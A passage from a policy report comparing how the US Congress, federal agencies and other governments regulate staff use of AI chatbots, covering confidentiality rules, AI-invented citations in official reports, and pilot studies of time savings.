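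House aides can choose from more chatbots than Senate aides but may share less information with them. The Senate's approved chatbots are all institutional products, and aides may use them with official data. Neither the framework nor the Senate's AI policy is public, so it is unclear whether "official Senate data" includes a constituent's medical history. As a precaution, Senator Elissa Slotkin's office bars staff from uploading any personal information about constituents.

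| Chamber and tool | What staff may enter | Date and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| House: ChatGPT Plus | Non-sensitive data, for research and evaluation | June 2023; later rules replaced it | Brennan Center |
| Senate: ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Bard | Non-sensitive data, for research and evaluation | December 2023; later rules replaced it | Brennan Center |
| House: commercial Copilot | Nothing, because the House blocked it | March 2024; the House bought a version with more protection in 2025 | Axios |
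| House: Microsoft 365 Copilot | Work material, and the user can connect email and files; nothing sensitive in prompts | September 2025; extended by August 2026 | Axios |
| House: Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude | Nothing sensitive, such as constituents' information | On the list by March 2026; still there in August | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Senate: Copilot Chat, Gemini Chat, ChatGPT Enterprise | Official Senate data | March 2026; unchanged in September | 404 Media |

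### Constituents' letters and unpublished drafts

People write to their representatives about deportation, debt, illness and disputes with government agencies. They expect the office to take up their case, which may mean contacting an agency, but not to share it with a software company. The House allows staff to draft replies with a chatbot but not to give it information that identifies the constituent. An aide answering a woman who was refused a disability benefit can describe the refusal in general terms, ask for a draft, and then add her name and the details of her case by hand. In a small town, though, a rare illness and an unusual job could identify someone even without a name.

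This rule was easier to apply when a chatbot had access only to what an aide typed. Copilot, as licensed by the House, can connect to the aide's mailbox, where the constituent's letter may already be. The House has not published its detailed guidance, so outsiders cannot tell how the rule applies to a letter that Copilot finds by itself.

Legislatures also protect work they have not yet published. POPVOX Foundation's *Unleashing Efficiency*, an early guide for congressional staff, quotes advice from the House's digital team not to share draft legislation, speeches or press releases with AI tools. An early draft can reveal what a member would give up in a negotiation, and investors could profit from seeing a draft tax clause early.

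Congress regulates the companies that supply chatbots. If an aide uses ChatGPT to draft a bill that would make AI companies liable for harm, the draft goes to a company with a strong interest in it. There is no public evidence that any supplier has exploited such a draft, and institutional contracts restrict who may read one. Ministries that regulate AI face the same conflict, but Congress can face it with any bill that affects the technology industry.

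The advice on drafts has become less strict as the products have changed. House officials saw Copilot as a safer way to keep congressional work within one system. A Republican aide told The Washington Post that he uses it to write amendments to spending bills, a use that the early advice would have discouraged.

### Members who run their own offices

The central administration decides which tools are safe, and members decide whether to use them. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation explained that some members had adopted AI throughout their offices while others had banned it completely (Tews, 2026, *Can Congress Use AI?*). The chambers' technology departments avoid telling offices how to use the approved tools because they want members to set the limits for their own staff.

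This respects the members' independence, but it leaves many aides without help. Wilson found that the departments had provided little training and that many staff were unsure which uses were appropriate. An aide who moves from a House office to a Senate one may have to learn a different list of tools, and rules can differ even between offices in the same chamber.

Differences between offices' rules also create competition. A Republican press secretary whose office limits AI told the Post it was unfair that other offices had an advantage, since her own could "churn out so many op-eds" if it were more comfortable with the technology. A member who wants staff to write everything themselves may publish less than a colleague who allows AI, which pressures the stricter office to relax its policy.

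Spending records show some of the AI tools House offices chose for themselves. The civic technology company POPVOX identified about $157,000 in payments for AI tools from January 2025 to March 2026, about 45% of it in the final three months. ChatGPT accounted for the largest share, followed by Otter.ai, a transcription service. One $300 payment went to xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, is not among the four that news reports list as approved for the House. The records do not show what the office used it for.

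### Political neutrality

The House's Copilot refuses requests for content that "criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups". The restriction is neutral in form because it applies to Democrats and Republicans alike. It also means that neither party can use a chatbot the House bought for everyone to write attacks on the other.

Criticising opponents is a normal part of a legislator's job, especially in the minority, where members have less power to pass bills and spend more time arguing against the majority's. A chatbot's refusal to criticise either party can therefore hinder the minority more. A similar limit would hardly matter in a ministry, because civil servants rarely need a chatbot to condemn a political party. In Congress, it gives press offices a reason to pay for a second chatbot with fewer restrictions.

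Neutrality is also one argument for a platform that Congress would run itself. In May 2026, acting Librarian of Congress Robert Newlen told senators that the Library was willing to lead development of one for both chambers, FedScoop reported. He stressed that it would keep legislative data confidential and that anything the Library produced for lawmakers had to be accurate and nonpartisan.

Newlen had earlier asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform that the Library's Congressional Research Service could train on confidential congressional data. He told a House subcommittee that the service could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson objected that no AI system can meet this standard and that an expensive platform would sit unused if the Library insisted on such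 accuracy. She noted that the service had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had a backlog of thousands.

A research service that members of both parties trust has more to lose from a false citation than a press office does. But its staff also make mistakes, and members who have no summary may turn to a consumer chatbot. A more useful test would compare the error rate of AI summaries that staff have checked with that of summaries they wrote unaided.

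### The last hand on a bill

House guidance prohibits staff from using AI to finalise legislation, make personnel decisions or generate deepfakes. Staff can use AI to suggest wording for legislation or write a first draft, but a person has to settle the final text. The *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template that congressional offices can adapt, similarly tells staff not to let AI replace human judgement on votes, casework or hiring.

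The main reason is accountability, because voters can remove a member who writes a bad law but have no such power over a chatbot. A second, practical reason is that a mistake in a statute is much harder to correct than one in a speech. A misplaced "or" can change who receives a benefit, and the error stays in force until the legislature or a court deals with it.

The rule is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the final step. As reported, it does not specify how carefully the person must read the text, so an aide who skims an AI draft and submits it unchanged could claim to have finalised it. It also does not cover documents that accompany a bill. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the garbled amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office, with Claude's time stamp still in it, broke no House rule. Yet many people will read only an amendment's summary, especially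 when members have filed hundreds of amendments.

### Complaints about secrecy and delay

In February 2025, POPVOX Foundation applied for House approval of an open-source chatbot it had built for new congressional staff and interns. The chatbot had a narrow purpose and was already available to the public. A congressional sponsor submitted it, as the House requires. Ten months later, on 17 December, the House had neither approved nor rejected it, according to Wilson's (2025) *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration’s Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation*. Members who had submitted other tools described similar delays.

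Wilson returned to the subject in her 2026 budget testimony, saying that House reviews often took more than a year and that some applicants received no formal reply. House members serve two-year terms, so a tool proposed at the start of a term may not arrive until the term is more than half over. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the model the House reviewed.

She blamed much of the delay on the House putting every tool through the same process, whatever its risk. A small update to an approved product joins the same queue as a new service that would handle constituents' records. She asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and create a faster route for low-risk tools, while keeping the full review for tools that need sensitive data. The AI centre that helps assess proposals had no staff or budget of its own.

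Wilson has a stake in the matter, since her organisation was waiting for a decision. But she is also a former deputy staff director of the committee that approves the tools, and POPVOX Foundation sells no software. Her example supports her argument fairly well. Staff might type something confidential even into a chatbot meant for interns, so some review was justified. But the tool did not need access to House data, and the developers would at least have learned what to fix from a refusal with reasons.

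She also complained that the process is a "black box" to both members and developers. In November 2023 the committee strongly encouraged the House's chief administrative officer to publish a list of AI uses, as the Library of Congress and the House Clerk already did. But a month later it announced that the list would be internal and that the committee would release selected information. In October 2024 the list was still marked for internal use only, though House staff could see which uses had been vetted.

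Secrecy has some security value, because an attacker who knows which programs an office runs can look for flaws in them. But the press has already reported the names of the main chatbots, and publishing general requirements for suppliers would reveal little about the House's defences. FedRAMP publishes its requirements and a list of the products it has certified. Congress could do the same and keep the details of each security review private.

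### What other parliaments allow

Some parliaments build narrow tools to limit the data that AI handles. In late 2023, Estonia's parliament began a pilot of two search assistants for members and staff that use OpenAI's models. According to Wilson's 2025 testimony, they search the parliament's legislative databases and the official gazette and answer questions in Estonian or English. These sources contain laws and legislative proposals rather than letters from constituents. But the questions go to an outside model, and a series of questions about one clause could reveal what a member is planning.

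Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has built a set of eight tools called Ulysses, one of which groups citizens' comments from online polls about draft laws. These comments can number in the tens of thousands. Citizens write them for the Chamber to consider, so confidentiality matters less than for a private letter. The greater risk is that an unusual but important argument is overlooked because the tool groups it with many more common ones.

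Italy's parliament uses AI to group similar amendments. In July 2025 its lower house also presented a tool that helps deputies write amendments, a task an American aide might do with Copilot. As in the US House, a member remains responsible for the text.

Parliaments also differ in who is legally responsible for a constituent's data. In Britain each MP, rather than the House of Commons, is the data controller for the personal data in their casework. If a caseworker pastes a constituent's medical history into a consumer chatbot, the MP may have to answer to the Information Commissioner, even if the House's technical staff consider the chatbot secure.

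Privacy law in several other countries restricts members less. Canada's federal Privacy Act covers government institutions but not the offices of members of parliament. New Zealand's privacy law excludes members acting in their official capacity, and Australia's exempts much of what members do as part of the political process. The American Privacy Act covers federal agencies but not Congress. Constituents in these countries have to rely more on the legislature's rules and their member's judgement, so it matters more that they can find out what those rules are.

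The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of more than 180 national parliaments, published *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* in December 2024. It advises parliaments to keep people in charge of decisions, assess risks before introducing a tool, manage their data carefully and train both members and staff. The guidelines are voluntary, and each parliament decides which chatbots to allow and what staff may enter into them. The United States Congress does not belong to the organisation, but the House's five guardrails address many of the same points. The House committee exchanged information directly with other parliaments while developing its policy.

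General guidelines suit a body whose members range from large parliaments with their own developers to small ones that depend on a few technicians. They are less helpful to an aide who needs to know whether a letter may be entered into a particular chatbot. Two legislatures have followed the principle of assessing risk first. The European Parliament decided in February 2026 to switch off built-in features until it understood them, and the US House ran an early trial of ChatGPT with non-sensitive data.

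### American state legislatures

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that many state legislatures have no rules on AI. In South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, state senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, emails to constituents, speeches and legislation. A member of Congress might divide this work among several aides, one of whom could notice an invented statistic, but Hulse has to check most of it herself.

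State lawmakers have also put AI-written text into law. In 2024 Arizona enacted a deepfake bill for which Representative Alexander Kolodin had ChatGPT write the definition of a deepfake. Kolodin chose to use the chatbot, and the legislature debated and passed the bill, so the members were still accountable for the text. A rule like the House's would probably have allowed this if a person settled the final wording.

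In many states, a central office of professional drafters must put a bill into its final form before a member can introduce it. The office can catch faulty definitions and references to nonexistent laws, whether a lawmaker or a chatbot made the mistake. But this review does not protect constituents' emails that lawmakers paste into a chatbot.

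## The rules governments set for civil servants

Civil servants have less say than congressional aides over which AI assistants they use, because a department can block a product for its whole staff. Several American agencies blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. By 2026 most of those agencies let staff use at least one assistant for official work.

### The first American blocks

The Environmental Protection Agency banned generative AI tools in May 2023 while it reviewed legal, security and privacy concerns. The General Services Administration blocked outside tools on government devices the next month. The Department of Veterans Affairs kept ChatGPT off its network and pointed to its existing ban on putting sensitive data into unapproved systems. The Social Security Administration temporarily blocked the technology on its devices. FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?* collected the positions of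 these four agencies and 14 others around the start of 2024.

The Department of Agriculture formally assessed ChatGPT and rated its risk as "high" in March 2023. That October, it prohibited outside AI tools for official work and on government equipment, with a review board to consider proposed uses. OpenAI disputed the relevance of a vulnerability that the assessment cited.

The Department of Energy gave a milder reason for blocking ChatGPT. A spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT* described the block as a chance to remind users of existing guidance. The department was already making exceptions and had opened a secure environment for testing. FedScoop reported that the department's headquarters began unblocking the public version later in 2024 for employees who could justify a need.

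Other agencies reviewed the same products and allowed them with conditions. Homeland Security approved ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2 for use with public information if employees took training and sought approval. The State Department let staff use generative AI with unclassified information. The early blocks are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the products were. An agency can impose a block in a day, while conditional approval requires written rules, training and someone to answer questions.

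Under presidents of both parties, the White House pushed agencies to set conditions on AI use rather than ban it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI discouraged outright bans. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but in April his budget office told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI and to write a generative AI policy by 29 December.

The National Archives blocked ChatGPT in May 2024, citing the risk to its data. It later introduced employees to Google's Gemini in a presentation that 404 Media obtained. The presentation suggests that the agency objected to ChatGPT's terms more than to chatbots in general.

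### What those agencies allow now

| Agency | Early rule | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Temporary block on ChatGPT, with exceptions | December 2025: staff may use a tool with the kinds of data it has approval for |
| Veterans Affairs | No ChatGPT on the network | June 2026: two chat tools available for work with patient information |
| Social Security | Temporary block on agency devices | April 2025: an in-house chatbot for staff |
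| General Services Administration | Block on outside tools, with an exception for research | 2025: an in-house chatbot for staff |
| Interior | No non-public data in unauthorised systems | February 2026: personal accounts for non-sensitive data, approved tools for sensitive data |
| Agriculture | Ban on outside tools for official work | May 2026: no generative AI policy yet, with new policies due by 31 December |

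The U.S. Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires employees to check every prompt against the limits of the tool they are using. They may not give personal or proprietary data to a tool approved only for open data. They must also consider what their prompts reveal in combination, which is hard for someone who asks an assistant twenty questions over a week. The policy exempts basic and applied research, and therefore much of the work of the department's national laboratories.

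The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) is unusual in explicitly permitting personal accounts, whether free or paid. However, the department counts "pre-decisional information" as sensitive, which limits the use of these accounts because many of the drafts a civil servant would want help with concern decisions not yet made. The policy also lets staff use sensitive data in one mode of a product but not another. They may use it in an authorised "work" mode that searches their email and files, but not in a "web" mode that sends text from the prompt over public networks.

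The Social Security Administration had a practical reason to replace its block on commercial AI assistants, because it intended to use technology to make up for job cuts, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025). Agencies can also get these tools much more easily now. GSA, which once blocked them for its own staff, announced in September 2026 that its AI agreements had widened access for about 3.5 million federal employees.

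At the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), AI use grew faster than the rules. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that the department had missed the December 2025 deadline for a generative AI policy. Of its 82 AI systems and projects in operation, 73 had started without a security authorisation. The 82 systems and projects include all kinds of AI, so the figure does not measure how many chatbots lacked approval. The inspectors blamed the department for putting AI adoption ahead of security and governance.

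Part of the problem is the work each review requires, which an agency avoids by blocking a program. USDA's difficulties included a shortage of people to read suppliers' terms of service and trouble finding out which model a commercial program uses. The number of generative AI uses to review also grew from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 agencies that GAO, the congressional audit office, examined.

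### National rules compared

The table gives the latest known central rule in six countries and the rule of one ministry in India. Most of these rules set minimum conditions, and a department can be stricter.

| Country and issuing body | Date | Consumer versions | Highest class of data | Training and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Government Digital Service, *AI Playbook* | February 2025 | Yes, if the department agrees, without sensitive or personal data | Departments decide, usually up to OFFICIAL, the tier for most government work | Departments must ensure staff have the skills; they publish records of tools with a significant effect on decisions |
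| Canada: Treasury Board Secretariat, guide on generative AI | September 2023, since revised | Yes, without personal or protected information | Depends on each tool's approval | Training recommended; institutions should identify AI-generated content |
| Australia: Digital Transformation Agency, AI policy 2.0 and guidance on public tools | 2025; the policy took effect on 15 December | Yes, if the agency agrees | OFFICIAL in public tools; higher levels only in authorised systems | Compulsory training; agencies publish statements on their AI use |
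| Netherlands: interior ministry, with other levels of government | April 2025 | No | No fixed ceiling; depends on a risk analysis | Employers must inform and train staff; EU law covers disclosure |
| India: finance ministry, for its own staff | 29 January 2025 | No | None | None |
| Japan: Digital Agency, guideline on generative AI | May 2025 | Only with approval and without confidential information | Confidentiality level 2 of 3, in contracted services | Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer and writes rules for users |
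| Chile: science ministry and the presidency's secretariat, advisory guidelines | December 2023 | Yes, without personal or confidential data | Non-confidential information | Advises openness about the use of AI |

Suppose an official wants to use the free version of ChatGPT to shorten a press release her department has already published. The guidance in Canada and Chile would let her. In Britain, Australia and Japan, she might first need her department's permission. In the Netherlands and at India's finance ministry, she would not be allowed to.

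These answers differ because the governments regulate different things. Australia mainly regulates which information staff can enter. In 2025 the government decided that they could put OFFICIAL material, which is routine and would do little or no damage if exposed, into public tools. The Netherlands focuses on the contract with the supplier. EU law requires an organisation to have a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf, and consumer terms are not written for that purpose. British data protection law has the same requirement, but British guidance deals with it by telling officials to keep personal data out of public tools. The British approach allows more harmless uses, while the Dutch one depends less on each employee noticing a name or an email address in a long document.

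Britain's rule has changed more in form than in substance. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) trace it in *Fault Lines* from guidance that civil servants should never enter sensitive or personal data, through a 2024 framework, to the *AI Playbook*. They interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI and found that the national documents gave local councils too little concrete guidance. Councils deliver most public services in Britain, including those for children with special educational needs, so a rule that works in a ministry may leave a social worker unsure what to do.

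Chile's guidelines, the oldest in the table still in their original form, are only advice. A new data protection law, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, would make careless handling of personal data riskier for Chilean public bodies whatever the guidelines recommend.

### The Dutch reversal

The Dutch government reviewed generative AI at eight national organisations in mid-2023, including the defence ministry and the tax authority. It found that many civil servants were already experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT and that their employers were asking for guidelines. The interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) also took advice from the government's lawyers and the data protection authority, and set out its provisional position that December in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023).

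Tools without a negotiated contract, such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and the image generator Midjourney, generally did not demonstrably comply with privacy and copyright law. In principle, national bodies and their contractors were therefore not allowed to use them where they risked breaking the law, unless both supplier and user could demonstrate compliance. The ministry stressed that this was not a categorical ban. Even for a contracted tool, an organisation had to assess data protection and the effects of the algorithm for each separate use, and submit the results to its chief information officer and data protection officer beforehand.

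The ministry was concerned that suppliers might use prompts to refine their models, and also about the data suppliers had already collected. They had trained their models on text copied from the internet, possibly including personal data and copyrighted books, and people had little chance of getting false information about themselves corrected. This helps explain why the rule also covered harmless prompts. An official who asks for a synonym reveals nothing, but is still using a model that may have been trained unlawfully.

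The argument for contracts is weak on training data, because the business version of an assistant often runs on the same model as the free one. A contract can promise the government that the data came from particular sources, and perhaps provide compensation if the promise is false, but it does not change the data. The argument is much stronger on prompts, retention and retraining, which the supplier can still control.

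The government replaced the position in April 2025. Organisations had found the old one unclear in places and often too restrictive, according to the ministry's second *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). They had also gained experience from pilots. The new rule, the ministry's *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*, encourages public bodies to consider generative AI when they look for solutions to problems. They may buy, build or use it if they:

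- comply with existing law
- make the purpose clear
- carry out a risk analysis with a varied group of experts
- involve the right people in the decision
- agree with the supplier on data sharing, retention and whether it may retrain models on prompts

The risk analysis includes an exit plan, so that the organisation can quickly stop using the AI if something goes wrong. The ministry also recommends European products and prefers open models, partly to avoid depending on countries outside the EU. For AI that staff can hardly avoid, such as the summaries in search engines, the ministry only asks them to be conscientious.

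The Dutch reversal relaxed the rule for organisations that buy an assistant but tightened it for employees who use their own consumer versions. In 2023 an organisation could in theory use an uncontracted tool if it proved that the tool was lawful. The 2025 position drops this exception and forbids using tools under consumer terms, even for individual use, because public bodies cannot negotiate those terms. It allows tests of new systems only in a controlled environment without sensitive data. It also covers provinces and municipalities, whereas the earlier position covered only national bodies.

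Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that public bodies had until the end of 2025 to comply. A small municipality without a contract or a team of experts may have gained little from the change, since its staff still had no assistant they could lawfully use.

### India's ban on every outside assistant

On 29 January 2025, India's finance ministry told its employees to avoid AI tools on office computers and devices because the tools endangered the confidentiality of government data and documents. The notice named ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. Reuters reported the notice a week later.

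Several governments were then restricting DeepSeek because of Chinese law, but the Indian ministry treated the American product the same way. That is consistent with its stated reason, since both companies are foreign to India and both receive whatever an official types. The ministry issued the notice three days before presenting the annual budget, whose contents it guards closely. The notice did not mention the budget, so any connection is a guess.

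The finance ministry's notice did not distinguish between a free app, a contracted service and a model on a government server. The day after the notice, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers. If the finance ministry's only concern was confidentiality, running an assistant on its own machines would have addressed most of it.

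A total ban has the advantage that nobody has to classify a document before deciding whether to paste it, but it leaves employees who would benefit from an assistant without an approved one. The ministry does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the notice, which does not bind the rest of the Indian government.

### Errors in official documents

Even if an AI assistant keeps every prompt secret, its answers can be wrong. For example, a language model can easily write a convincing reference to a book that doesn't exist, because references have a very regular form.

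In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw a colleague credited with a book he had never heard of. He found references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

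Deloitte corrected the report that October and repaid the last instalment of its fee, a little under A$100,000. In the new version, the firm disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. Deloitte did not publicly attribute the errors to the model, though invented references are a typical sign of AI use. The department said the review's substance and recommendations were unchanged.

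The model ran in the department's own cloud, under its own licence. Most of the rules in this field aim for this arrangement to protect secrecy, but it gave no protection against false references.

In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health by a commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the report's more than 500 cited sources did not exist. The Washington Post reported that some of the links contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to sources. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version, but did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

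In both cases outsiders found the errors after publication, but the consequences differed. Australia had a contract and got some of its money back. No refund was available from the American commission, so it answered only to the president and, indirectly, voters.

The Dutch government told parliament in 2025, in *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, that each organisation remains responsible for the results of generative AI even when it hires someone else to do the work. An organisation can exercise that responsibility only if it knows that its contractor used AI. In the Australian case, the public learned that the contractor had used AI only from the corrected report.

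### What human review can catch

Most governments respond to this risk by requiring a person to check the output. Energy's employees bear "ultimate responsibility" for the accuracy of anything they use from an assistant and must verify facts more thoroughly when the risk is higher. Interior requires a person to review AI output before it goes into an official document and asks staff to name the tool and the date in any document that AI significantly influenced. Australian guidance tells public servants that they must be able to explain and justify their advice, regardless of who or what helped write it.

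These rules assign blame more reliably than they prevent mistakes. Consultants at Deloitte and officials at the employment department presumably read the review before publication, but an invented reference looks real, so someone reading for sense will not notice it. Someone has to look up each source, which at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours for a report with 500 references. None of the three rules requires this check. Software can search library databases for each title, but a person still has to judge whether a real source supports the claim.

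Disclosure helps if it comes before publication, because it tells readers what kind of error to look for. Interior's rule would require a note in a report like Deloitte's if the department wrote it with AI. Energy favours transparency but requires labels only on direct AI output with a legal or binding effect, so a policy report that an employee had edited might not need one.

The weaknesses of relying on individual users are clearest in medicine. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets staff use two general chat tools with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that, in a sample of prompts staff had shared with one another, the most common clinical uses were drafting notes and summarising a patient's care. VA did not check these prompts centrally,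 although research has found that a prompt's wording affects the error rate.

Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that the inspectors cited research in which AI introduced errors or left out correct information in 1% to 3% of cases involving patient data. If that rate applied to VA, 10 to 30 of every 1,000 notes would contain a fault. The research did not test VA's tools, and newer models may do better. A doctor who has just seen the patient will also catch some faults, but may be more likely to miss an omitted allergy than an incorrect one.

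VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility, so they had not classed either tool as "high-impact", the federal category that requires testing before use and human oversight. But VA had put a specialised product for writing up clinical visits in that category, even though staff were using the chat tools for similar work and the danger to patients depends on the task.

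VA also had no way to label notes that AI had written. If a patient received the wrong drug because of a faulty summary, investigators might never learn that a chatbot was involved, and they could not search for other notes with the same fault. The inspectors' three recommendations covered oversight of the tools, a reassessment of whether they are high-impact, and monitoring through VA's existing safety programmes. VA agreed to two of them and agreed in principle to the third. It has begun working with the Defense Health Agency so that staff can report incidents involving AI, but someone must still notice an error and suspect that AI caused it.

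## What the pilots measured

Inspectors at Veterans Affairs reviewed two chat tools that staff were already using with patient information. A pilot lets an institution look for problems before it decides whether to relax a restriction for everyone.

Pilots are a good way to find out how often people use an assistant and for which tasks, what the licences and training cost, and whether staff feel confident about the rules. They can also reveal files that colleagues have shared too widely.

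The pilots provide much less information about rare events. Suppose 175 people use a chatbot for a year and none of them causes a serious leak. Statisticians estimate the highest leak rate still reasonably consistent with this result by dividing three by the number of people observed. That gives about 1.7% of users a year, or almost 700 leaks in a workforce of 40,000. The rate could be even higher if some leaks went unnoticed.

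The main published trials took place in 2024 and 2025, so they tested older models. In Australia's trial, Copilot ran on a version of GPT-3.5 until May 2024, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*. The findings about factual errors and poor spreadsheets are probably out of date, but those about careless file sharing and how people estimate their own time depend less on the model.

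### Asking staff how much time they saved

In the largest trial, 12 British government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 employees from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that 7,115 of them answered a survey near the end of the trial. They estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the midpoint of each range, counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

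The 60-minute cap understates the benefit to anyone who saved more. But people have to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot, and those who like a tool may be more willing to answer a survey about it, which would raise the average. The true average could easily be below 26 minutes. If everyone who did not respond saved nothing, it would be about 9 minutes across all 20,000 licences, though that is too pessimistic because around 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once in any 30 days.

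Australia's trial ran for the first half of 2024, with about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), participants estimated that they saved up to an hour a day on summarising, writing first drafts and searching for information. Only a third of them used Copilot daily, so most cannot have saved an hour every day. Up to 7% said Copilot added time to some activities. The participants had nominated themselves, and only 831 people completed the final survey.

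Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 volunteers from 14 state agencies over a year. The state got the contract quickly by using a temporary purchasing policy specific to the pilot (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2025). According to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025), participants averaged 35 minutes a day with the chatbot and estimated that this saved them 95 minutes.

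The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the time saved as 95 minutes per day, but the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania had specified that the figure applied to days when employees used the tool. Someone who used ChatGPT two days a week would have saved an average of 38 minutes per working day. The state also warned in *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) that the volunteers did not represent its whole workforce. City & State Pennsylvania (2025) reported that only 136 of them gave feedback, and that some reported trouble getting accurate citations and extracting text from PDF files.

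### Diaries and observed tasks

Britain's Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the cross-government trial and ran its own evaluation. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that the two groups were equally satisfied, which suggests that volunteers' enthusiasm did not explain all of the positive feedback. But only 18% of the diaries the department analysed came from the random group.

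Participants kept these diaries for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the result and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. The department counted time spent on unneeded work, such as making an unnecessary picture, as a loss. With this adjustment, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours.

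The department then watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst marked each piece of work for accuracy and quality without knowing which group had produced it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
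| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each group had only two or three people, so one unusually slow worker could greatly change its average. The slide task still shows why time alone is a poor measure. Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, but someone would have had to correct their slides.

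The evaluation did not find robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity. Colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement either, though the department asked only six of them. Measuring productivity was not a key aim and the department collected little data on it, so the result is weak evidence against a productivity gain.

### Comparing users with their colleagues

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which also took part in the cross-government trial, compared staff who had Copilot licences with staff who did not. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 licences between October 2024 and March 2025. The department asked 1,716 users, and 2,535 colleagues without licences in similar grades and business areas, how long they spent on eight routine tasks. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

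The 19 minutes is an average across the eight tasks, not a daily total. The savings ranged from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. By these figures, an official who did all eight tasks every day would save 155 minutes a day, yet when the department asked users directly about their daily saving, only 30% reported more than an hour. Few people may do all eight tasks daily, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the 19 minutes as a rough estimate.

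The estimate also depends heavily on a statistical adjustment for people's interest in AI. Without it, the saving was 10 to 12 minutes. The department suggests the adjustment raised the estimate because AI enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks when they don't have Copilot. That is possible, but the department measured interest in AI near the end of the trial, when months with Copilot could already have changed it, so the adjustment may have introduced a new error. Surveying people before the trial and allocating licences at random would have avoided much of this uncertainty.

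### Counting finished cases

Two government offices in Brazil's Federal District measured how long cases took to process. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 20-hour course that taught their staff to use AI assistants. At the health department's internal control office, which handles disciplinary cases, average processing time fell by 18.2% in 2024, from almost 18 days to less than 15. At a similar office in the economic development department, it fell by 50% in 2025, while the number of technical reports rose by 85%.

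These figures come from the government's case-management system, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. But Gomes had no comparison office, and other things changed at the same time. The government created a new advisory office within the health unit at the end of October 2023, just before the year of the improvement. The unit also handled an emergency batch of overdue cases in 2023, which may have made that year unusual. Gomes devised the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the report on the health office, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

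The offices had no budget for AI, so staff used the free versions of commercial assistants, which many rules in other countries prohibit or limit to harmless information. The law barred staff from exposing confidential case data to outside systems, so they loaded regulations and reference documents into customised assistants instead. At the economic development office, a person had to review every AI-assisted draft. The health office's report recorded no AI-related problems, but this is only mildly reassuring because free accounts give employers no central log to check for them.

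### Why the British results seem to conflict

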